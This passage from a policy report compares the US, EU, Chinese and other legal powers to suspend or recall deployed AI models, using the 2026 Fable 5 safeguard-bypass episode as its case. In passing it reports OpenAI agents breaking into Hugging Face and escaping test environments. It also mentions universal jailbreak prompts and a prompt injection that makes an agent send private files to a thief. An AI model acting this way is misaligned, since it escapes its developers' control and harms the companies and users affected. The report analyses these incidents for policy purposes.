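| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Not reported |
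| Appeal | To the Secretary within 48 hours, and to a federal appeals court within 60 days | A hearing at Commerce, and a court only after a final order | Not reported |
| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and prison for wilful violations | Not reported |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The Department of Homeland Security could not have suspended Fable 5 under Lieu's bill, because the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and Amazon's researchers found the bypass by testing the model. The suspected Chinese access to Mythos would probably not have counted either, because the bill covers what an AI system does against its makers' wishes, not who uses it.

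If a criminal had used Amazon's technique in a real attack, the answer would be less clear. The bill's definition of a loss of control includes a model pursuing a goal that its "developer or operator" did not intend. Anthropic did not intend its model to help a criminal, but it could argue that the model had done what the user asked. The bill does not define "operator", so a court would have to decide whether the word includes that user.

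Excluding testing avoids penalising the developers who look hardest for weaknesses, but the exclusion may be too wide. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the company Hugging Face, in a breach that began during an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill might not cover that breach, even though it had just shown why the bill was needed. Limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment would protect testers without exempting an attack on a real company.

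Under the bill, any order must be proportionate to the incident. The department must also consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, switch off one capability or return users to an earlier version. The bill calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", and it closely resembles the range of responses that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023.

The bill is weaker on ending an order, since an order has no expiry date. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary does not respond within five days, the request is treated as denied. The company can then appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the bill sets no deadline for that court.

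### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is mainly about disclosure and outside checks, but section 8 includes a power to halt a model. If the bill had been law, Lutnick could have issued a provisional order on the afternoon of 12 June, before anyone had completed a technical assessment. He would first have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there was no time.

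The order would have had to describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the suspension and any repair that could remove the risk. Congress would have received a copy within three days. These requirements would have addressed most of the complaints about the June letter. Commerce could also have restricted only certain uses or users, which might have let people keep using Fable 5 for ordinary work.

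Anthropic could have appealed by requesting a hearing, at which Commerce would have had to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. But Commerce would have had 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. No court could have reviewed the order, except on constitutional claims, until Commerce made it final, and a provisional order can last 45 days. Fable 5 was offline for about 19 days, so the whole suspension could have passed without a judge examining the evidence.

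It is uncertain whether Amazon's finding would have met the trigger. On Anthropic's account, the bypass found minor flaws and could not plausibly have contributed to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If officials were right that it gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos, such harm is at least conceivable. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which limits the Secretary less than the ordinary meaning of "imminent" would. A risk can be present as soon as a model is vulnerable, even if nobody is planning an attack.

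The bill also leaves the baseline for uplift unclear. It covers help with a cyberweapon that "is not publicly available", so Anthropic could have argued that GPT-5.5 and other public models gave the same help. But the bill excludes information from the definition of risk only if people can get something similar from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Officials could have argued that this makes rival models irrelevant. Their reading would stop companies from using each new model to justify the next, but it would also let Commerce suspend one company's model for help that all its competitors provide. Even on that reading, part of Amazon's test would have favoured Anthropic, because that part used code whose flaws were already public.

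Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's stated reason for the June order was the risk that foreign military-intelligence services would get the models. In a similar case, officials could still use export controls by claiming to act against a lesser or different risk, even though Section 8 appears to ban a repeat of that order. Congress could close this gap by stating whether remote use of a model is an export.

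### Anthropic's draft and the Senate's

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would need a federal judge's order to suspend a model. Independent evaluators registered with the department would first assess developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* adds that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

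If this had been the law in June, Lutnick's letter would have had no legal force. He would have had to persuade a judge that more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, were imminent. On the public evidence he would probably have failed, because the government has published no test of its own and weaker models reproduced the results that Amazon reported. He might also have lacked an independent evaluator's assessment, because Amazon, which found the bypass, is a large investor in Anthropic.

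Anthropic has an interest in a law that would have kept its product on sale. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, an Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments" and called its policies sensible. AI safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that some were "viscerally angry" and that the company promised to revise the draft.

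The advocates' objection has some merit. The draft restricts the government by setting a high threshold, requiring a judge's approval and preventing every other agency from acting. A bypass that let criminals shut down one hospital's computers might endanger a dozen patients without meeting the threshold. Companies could also pay their evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who hoped to keep a client might still hesitate to report an imminent catastrophe.

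Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the aim was to let Commerce ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". Of the triggers these proposals describe, this one comes closest to covering a safeguard bypass. He also said that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wants in law. Mowshowitz found that troubling because negotiations tend to start from a company's opening request, and he considered even these terms too weak.

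Three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a further bill in September. According to a Reuters report summarised in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the bill would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. A power to block a *release* might not have helped officials in June, because Fable 5 had been on sale for two days when they heard about the bypass.

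### What states can do

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names three state laws on the safety of the most capable models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (effective 1 January 2027) and Illinois's SB 315. The FRONTIER Act would take over their main subjects, which are risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. California can fine a developer that breaks its law, but none of the three laws appears to expressly let a state official order a model off the market.

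State officials could therefore have asked whether Anthropic had followed its published safety framework, but they probably could not have suspended Fable 5 under these laws. A state attorney general might have more success with ordinary consumer-protection law, for example by asking a court to stop a company from advertising safeguards it knew did not work. That would take much longer than an emergency order, but state attorneys general eventually got repairs from Hyundai and Kia after the federal regulator refused to order a recall.

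The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in its three subject areas. It would preserve generally applicable laws, rules for businesses that use AI, and protections for children. Anthropic's draft would also override some state rules, but Cimino said the company would make it clearer that states could regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

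The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports, and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Alan Butler, the president of a privacy group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

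### Agency orders and court orders

The main choice in these proposals is whether an official can suspend a model alone or must first persuade a judge. An official can act faster; Lutnick acted about a day after senior officials heard of Amazon's finding. But federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, and in urgent cases without hearing the other side. Under Anthropic's plan, the evaluator's assessment could delay a suspension more than the judge would.

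The value of speed depends on how likely the bypass is to be dangerous and how long a mistaken suspension lasts. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a reported bypass is dangerous. Suppose also that a judge needs two days to decide and always decides correctly, while an official suspends the model at once and takes 18 days to correct a mistake. Let H be the harm per day from leaving a dangerous bypass open, and C the cost per day of a needless suspension. The expected losses are:

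- Court first: 0.1 × 2 × H = 0.2H
- Agency first: 0.9 × 18 × C = 16.2C

The immediate order is better only if H is more than 81 times C. If a judge reviewed the official's order and ended a mistaken suspension after three days, the second figure would fall to 2.7C, and H would only need to exceed 13.5 times C. Quick review makes it much easier to justify letting an official act first. The numbers are invented, and real judges make mistakes too, but the length of a wrongful suspension matters as much as the speed of the first order.

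Judges would catch some errors that officials miss, because they hear from both sides. Anthropic could have shown a judge its tests of weaker models, and the government would have had to produce the National Security Agency's reasoning, in a closed session if necessary. But judges cannot test a bypass themselves, and they often defer to officials on national security. A judge with only an official's summary on the first afternoon might well have approved the June order. Court review would be more useful a few days later, once independent testers had tried the bypass.

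A court also offers better protection against abuse, including the kind that some people suspected in June because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. An official who can lift a suspension at will can demand concessions that have nothing to do with the bypass. It is still unclear, for example, which of Anthropic's four commitments the government required. A judge would have to give reasons and limit the conditions to the danger that justified the order.

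A wealthy developer could also abuse the process by prolonging a court case while a dangerous bypass remained open, which is a good reason not to make every suspension wait for a full hearing. The best compromise is probably to let Commerce suspend a model immediately but have the order lapse after about five days unless a judge confirms it. Congress could achieve most of this by amending the FRONTIER Act to allow court review of provisional orders.

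### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by 1 December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills that the old Congress has not passed when the new one meets in January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

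The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected as their caucus chair, wants a vote before the current Congress ends. Even if he does not get one, he will have much more influence over what the House considers next year.

Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November she published a summary of a new version, which would override state laws only where they are weaker than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed, so the wording of the emergency powers could still change. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. After the Hugging Face breach, another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, had pushed for new language on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker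 hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

Thune will no longer be Senate majority leader in January, and Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee, so Klobuchar's party will decide whether the bill the three are negotiating moves forward. Anthropic's draft is still a company proposal with no known sponsor.

Any bill will still need Republican support because the Democrats will have fewer than the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and fewer than the two-thirds in each house needed to override a veto. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in AI safety but considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Until Congress acts, an official who wants a deployed model withdrawn quickly will probably use export controls again, and the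 developer will have to decide whether to comply before challenging the order in court.

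## Withdrawal powers in the European Union and elsewhere

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, an express legal power to take general-purpose AI models off the market. These are models that can do many different tasks, such as Fable 5. The US government has no such express power. The Commission exercises its power largely through its AI Office. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), enforcement began on 2 August 2026, a month after Fable 5 returned, so the Commission could not have used the power in June.

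The Act's terms do not fit hosted models well. Article 3 defines recall and withdrawal for AI systems, but the Commission's power applies to the models those systems run on. If the same definitions apply to models, cutting off a hosted model's existing customers is a recall, because it disables something they already have, and turning away new customers is a withdrawal. The Commission would need to order both to achieve the same result as the June shutdown.

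### From an alert to an order

The procedure can start with the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority of the panel must approve the alert and that it must include the relevant facts and a justification. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, and it can act without one.

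The next step is an evaluation under *Article 92*. In the European Commission's published text, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before evaluating a model. If the provider's documents do not settle whether it is complying with the Act, the Office can evaluate the model to find out. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities that could significantly affect the EU market, for example through harm to public health or security.

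Officials can act on reasonably foreseeable harm without waiting for an attack. The law's definition of the most advanced capabilities includes those that only match the leading models', so a developer could not escape it by showing that a rival's product is just as dangerous. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 would have mattered less under this law than its finding that the small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit.

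The evaluators can demand far more access than outside testers usually get. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) allows them to ask for the model's weights, its source code and the servers that run it. They can also have the provider switch off logging that would reveal what they are testing. With this access, they could compare the bypassed model with a version without safeguards to find out how much of the model's capability the bypass exposes. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners with a provider or have had a contract with one in the previous 12 months.

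The power to order a withdrawal is in *Article 93*, also in the European Commission's text. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk";
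- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Read literally, Article 93 requires an evaluation only before the Commission can demand a repair, so a repair requires more evidence than a withdrawal. A court would probably reject that result, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate. But Article 93 sets no minimum level of harm, no time limit on a withdrawal and no conditions for a model's return. The FRONTIER Act proposed in the United States is more specific on all three points.

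Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter, but it can reopen the case if the provider breaks them. As far as the public knows, Anthropic's four commitments to the US government in June were not legally binding.

### Urgent measures and fines

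The implementing act lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a provisional finding that the provider has infringed the Act, but a dangerous bypass is not automatically an infringement, since even a careful provider's model can have one. A provider might also argue in court that the Commission gave itself a power the legislature had not granted, because Article 93 does not mention interim measures.

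The Act calls its ordinary measures "requests", but a provider that ignores one can be fined under Article 101. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that a provider can also be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing evaluators access to the model.

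Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The draft allowed 14, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The provider can then ask for the evidence in the file, although some documents are open only to its outside lawyers and experts. This right would have helped Anthropic in June, but it begins with the preliminary findings, and the Commission can order a model off the market before sending them. The English text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, confirms that the Commission can request measures before opening proceedings for a fine.

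### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission has so far requested information from companies. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers and dealt with the requests directly. The Commission sent one set of questions, on security, outside testing and monitoring after release, to developers of some of the most advanced models, and another, on copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies.

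On 11 September a journalist asked the European Commission about incidents in which OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped their test environments. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that providers should "get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen considers this the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over particular incidents. The Commission also convened a special meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control.

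Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic, though that word may be too strong. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that requests for information always come first and that investigations were also possible. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that her staff were still analysing the answers to the August questions 11 weeks after the first requests. She admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

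On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, what had happened in Europe and what the companies had changed. It was still gathering information in late November, when campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to use every step of the procedure, including removal from the market (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission had announced no order against any model.

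Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. The exemption covers work on a model before its release, so it should not protect a provider when someone bypasses the safeguards of its deployed model. The Commission could treat a finding like Amazon's as evidence about a product on the market.

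### What the Code of Practice asks of a provider

The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves out most of the detail. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies it. Signing is voluntary, and providers can comply with the Act in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a provider sets its own criteria for an acceptable risk, explains them to the AI Office, and releases a model only if it meets them. The safeguards must be robust to deliberate attacks, such as jailbreaking. After release, the provider must keep monitoring the model. If it has reason to believe that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds, it must reassess the model and update its report to the AI Office.

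A known bypass therefore makes the risk unacceptable only if it undermines the provider's argument that the model is safe enough. For Fable 5, that argument would have held under Anthropic's account of Amazon's finding, but not under the officials' account.

If the provider concludes that the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the Code requires it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess the risk before continuing. This commitment is stronger than the one in Anthropic's February 2026 policy for most models. The weakness of the Code's requirement is that the provider makes the first judgement using criteria it wrote, which may tolerate some public universal bypasses, as Anthropic's did in 2025. The AI Office can challenge the criteria, but it needs time and evidence to do so.

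The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. These deadlines apply when the model caused or may have caused harm. If a tester finds a bypass that nobody has used, there is usually no serious incident to report, however dangerous the bypass is.

### A universal bypass in the EU procedure

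Suppose a researcher posts a prompt online that unlocks nearly all the cyber help a hosted model should refuse. The developer has signed the Code but cannot say when it will have a repair. The Code obliges it to reassess the model at once, and a responsible developer might suspend the model itself. If it decides that the risk is still acceptable and the AI Office disagrees, the full procedure might take this long:

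| Step | Rough time | What affects it |
|---|---|---|
| The scientific panel agrees on an alert | 1–3 weeks | The panel needs a majority |
| The AI Office asks questions and studies the answers | 4–11 weeks | The August requests took at least 11 |
| The AI Office consults the Board and evaluates the model | 4–12 weeks | The Commission sets the deadline for access |
| Dialogue, hearing and decision | 2–6 weeks | The provider normally has ten working days to respond |
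| **Total** | **11–32 weeks** | |

These are guesses, apart from the 11 weeks and the ten working days, which come from a general EU product rule that the Act applies to model providers. The AI Office could save several weeks by going straight to an evaluation, since an investigation of systemic risk does not require questions first. That would leave 7 to 21 weeks.

Staffing may matter as much as the law. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety. The Commission is building secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which may make evaluations faster. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so officials would have some earlier work to draw on.

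Even seven weeks is far too slow for this bypass, because criminals could use the prompt the same afternoon, and it is longer than most repairs take. If the developer blocked the technique after ten days, the procedure would probably end with binding commitments, such as testing new variants every month. Those commitments would be useful, but they would not have protected anyone during the ten days.

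In an emergency, the Commission has two shorter routes. It could request a withdrawal without an evaluation, which might take two to four weeks with a hearing, or days if the case were too urgent for one. It could also order interim measures within days, but would then have to identify an infringement. The best candidate is a breach of the Article 55 duty to reduce systemic risks, since a developer that leaves a dangerous public bypass open is arguably not reducing them. The developer would reply that it had followed the Code and was working on a repair. The Commission has not yet tried either route, so nobody knows which side a court would favour.

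An EU order would also apply only to the EU market. A developer could carry it out more easily than the June order, because users' location is easier to check than their nationality. However, attackers outside the EU would still have access to the model, and those inside could disguise their location. The order would protect Europeans much better if the developer switched the model off everywhere.

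### The Cyber Resilience Act

A second EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has much shorter deadlines. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and ENISA. From December 2027, manufacturers must also correct, withdraw or recall products that don't meet the law's security requirements.

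The Act covers hosted models only in part. It generally excludes services that people use only through a website. But it treats an app installed on a phone or computer as a product, and it also covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed and that the app needs in order to work. A hosted model would probably count as part of the developer's own app, but the Act might not protect a business that sends requests directly to the same model.

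Whether a bypass counts as an exploited vulnerability is less clear. The Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the weakness in a system without its owner's permission. This definition fits a hidden instruction on a web page that makes a user's AI agent send private files to a thief. It fits less well when a criminal with an ordinary account gets a model to write attack code, because the developer let that person use the service, though not for this purpose. Amazon's finding would not have required a report either way, because its researchers were not malicious.

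### China's duty to stop and correct

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have been in force since August 2023. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem by means such as further training, and report to the authorities. If a user uses the service for illegal activity, the provider must warn them, restrict their functions, or suspend or terminate their service.

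A single illegal answer is enough to create these duties, so the trigger is almost as strict as one based on any bypass. The rule is workable because the first remedy is to fix the problem. Where no other law sets the penalty, Article 21 allows the authorities to order a provider to correct a violation within a time limit, and to suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. An earlier draft gave providers three months to retrain a model to stop it producing the same content again, but the final version dropped that deadline.

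However, China's rules are a poor template for judging danger. Illegal content there includes political speech, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, so a provider may have to correct an answer that would not help anyone carry out an attack, even if other models give the same answer. The rules also apply only to services for the public in mainland China, though the authorities can have foreign services blocked there.

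### The blocks on Grok

In January 2026, several governments blocked Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, because it was altering photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them sexual at users' request. Most users did not have to bypass any safeguards to get these images.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia did so on 11 January, and the Philippines followed within days. xAI had already limited image generation on X to paying users, which governments considered inadequate. In mid-January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that it would block such images in places where they were illegal.

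Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, after its communications regulator said that X had put additional safeguards in place. Indonesia's communications ministry restored access on 1 February, after X sent it a letter setting out steps to prevent misuse. The ministry did so on the condition that it could block Grok again if it found further violations. The blocks lasted about 12 days in Malaysia and 22 in Indonesia, compared with 19 for Fable 5.

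These governments had an easier decision than US officials did in June. The harm was visible and anyone could check whether Grok still produced the images, so the governments did not need to estimate uplift or consult an intelligence agency. Their remedy was cruder, because a national block also removes the chatbot's harmless uses, and people can get around it with a virtual private network. A ban on editing photographs of real people would have been enough if the governments could have relied on xAI to enforce it.

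The EU responded to the same images in January by opening a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, but left Grok available. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the EU has since banned the sale and use of AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, effective 2 December. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum percentage for ignoring an order to withdraw a general-purpose model.

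## What withdrawal costs legitimate users

When Indonesia blocked Grok, people who had never asked it for an indecent picture also lost access. The June suspension also cut off everyone who used Fable 5 for ordinary work. Willison (2026), a software developer, had written a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. His access ended at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, less than five hours after Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter. He got an error message with an instruction to use the older Opus 4.8.

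### Subscribers and businesses

Some subscribers lost money as well as access. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* reports that many people had upgraded their plans to try Fable 5, which Anthropic had included in those plans only until 23 June. Anthropic offered partial refunds to those who had bought or upgraded a plan between 9 and 14 June, but some American customers were still waiting for them. Customers in the EU reportedly had more success, because EU law gives them 14 days to cancel a digital service. When the model returned, Anthropic included it in most plans for another seven days, capped at half of the weekly usage limit, and then charged for it separately.

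Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products had to react overnight. Notion, which makes software for notes and team projects, moved its customers' custom agents to Opus 4.8, according to the notice in IsDown's *Outage in Notion* (2026). Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) records that requests to Fable 5 failed at the web-hosting company Netlify, so its customers presumably had to choose another model themselves.

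Law firms quickly issued advice based on the episode. Steptoe, a US firm, warned against relying on a single model for critical work, because it could become unavailable indefinitely without warning. It added that the order, taken to its logical extreme, might make global firms decide by citizenship which staff could use which tools. In London, Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) pointed out that most contracts with AI providers let the provider suspend the service to comply with regulation, which may leave customers with no remedy. It advised companies to find out which of their processes would stop if a model were withdrawn with 48 hours' notice or less. Both firms sell this kind of advice, and neither described a client that had lost money.

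### Cyber defenders

The most organised protest came from people who defend computer networks. By Sunday 14 June, more than 80 security executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, Reuters reported in its story about Lutnick's letter. Two days later, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put the number of signatories at nearly 150. The signatories complained in the open letter, quoted in Fortune (2026), that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers.

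According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the signatories also argued that other leading models had the problem Amazon had found. This somewhat weakens their complaint, because if weaker models could find the same flaws, defenders could use those models too and lost little on such tasks when Fable 5 was withdrawn. Even before the suspension, Fable 5's classifiers were supposed to block harder work, such as developing exploits. The signatories may still be right about the tasks in between, such as repairing a large program, which Fable 5 was allowed to do and may have done better than its rivals.

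The clearest loss was to Anthropic's trusted partners, who had used Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards for defensive work and had no equal substitute. They went without it for at least two weeks, and partners not on the list the Commerce Department approved on 26 June waited longer. There is apparently no public estimate of how many flaws they would have found in that time.

### Allied governments

The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reports that the order treated Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy like every other foreign country. Many close allies were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Other allies lost only the prospect of access, since Anthropic's limited release in April had left many governments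 and EU institutions struggling to get any, according to Antena 3's *După blocarea Mythos, Anthropic a oprit accesul la un nou model AI*, which draws on Politico.

Politicians abroad described the damage in stronger terms. mitk.am's *«Զարթոնքի կոչ»* (2026) collects European reactions, including a claim by the British MP Al Carns that British companies and hospitals had been trying out Fable 5. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, judged the disruption minimal because the model had been public for only three days, so any trials had barely begun. But she warned that if such blocks became frequent, British companies that build on American models would fall a step behind their US rivals, and American companies would have less reason to hire in London.

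The greater harm abroad is probably a loss of trust, which continues after access returns. In a memorandum a week before the order, the US president had told the country's security agencies to ensure that no supplier could disable an AI system American forces depend on. Just Security points out that the government then made Anthropic do this to US allies. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, concluded that a nation dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight".

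### What researchers have measured

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses the suspension to measure what users lost. It compares pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, from two groups using Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. One group lost access to Fable 5, while the other used Opus 4.8 throughout. The suspension is a good natural experiment because it affected every Fable 5 user on a date none of them chose. Any other cause of a difference between the groups would have had to affect only Fable 5 users and, like the suspension, start on 12 June and end on 1 July.

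If the study is right, programmers who lost Fable 5 completed about as much work without it. But the study counted pull requests, which does not measure how difficult or how good the work was, and users had had only three days to learn what the new model could do. The result also covers only programming. There seems to be no comparable measurement for defenders, hospitals or governments, and no reliable estimate of the total cost in dollars.

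Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT gives some idea of what happens when people lose a chatbot with no close substitute. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that the output of Italian users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by around 50% in the first two business days. *Beyond Code* (2025) put the immediate fall in productivity at 8.7%, though this may be an underestimate because some people got around the ban with virtual private networks. According to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), less experienced programmers produced more and better code without ChatGPT. These findings vary too widely to estimate the effect of losing Fable 5, and its users could still use Opus 4.8.

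Anthropic's accounts do not show a large loss either. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company warned in its share prospectus that similar government actions could cause "significant reputational harm", but gives no figure for sales lost in June. Revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which was slow for Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to the quality of the models, Fable's data retention and perhaps the season, not to the suspension. The suspension fell almost entirely in the second quarter, so third-quarter revenue could show only its after-effects.

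### The cost of stricter safeguards

A developer that keeps a model on sale by making its classifiers stricter also burdens legitimate users, though usually fewer of them than withdrawal would, and for longer. Published false-alarm rates vary widely with the kind of request. The classifiers that Anthropic tested in January refused 0.05% of requests in real use, or one in 2,000, so a person who sent 40 requests a day would meet a refusal about once in 50 days. But in Anthropic's earlier test of rapid repairs, the repaired classifier blocked 21.5% of harmless advanced biology questions, so a biology student asking such questions would have been blocked about one time in five. An average over all users can hide this burden, because most of them never ask about anything close to a forbidden subject.

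When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it did not say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier would flag. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that BridgeMind, a group that tests models, reran its coding tests and found that the debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 and the refactoring score (for reorganising existing code) from 73.6 to 38.4. BridgeMind blamed the classifier for sending too many tasks to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified these scores, and they are oddly low for answers from Opus 4.8, which is a capable model. The test may have counted some blocked requests as failures.

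The biology classifier better shows how many harmless requests a wide safety margin can catch. In Anthropic's tests, the August update let Fable 5 answer about 85% of the biology requests that the original classifier would have sent to a weaker model. These requests included everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork.

In a hypothetical case where a stricter classifier removed 5% of a model's value to the average user, that user would lose as much over 380 days as in a 19-day suspension. A security tester who lost half the model's value would lose that much in only 38 days. Stricter safeguards therefore usually harm users as a whole less than a suspension does, provided that the developer keeps refining them, but specialists can lose more from them than from a short suspension.

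### Weighing the harm against the loss

An official who is considering a suspension until a fix arrives can compare the cost of acting with the cost of waiting. Leaving the model up for T days costs hT, where h is the expected extra harm per day from the bypass. Suspending it costs bT + K, where b is the model's daily value to legitimate users and K is the one-off cost of disruption, including refunds, rewritten software and lost trust. Suspension pays if hT is greater than bT + K, which is the same as

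(h − b)T > K

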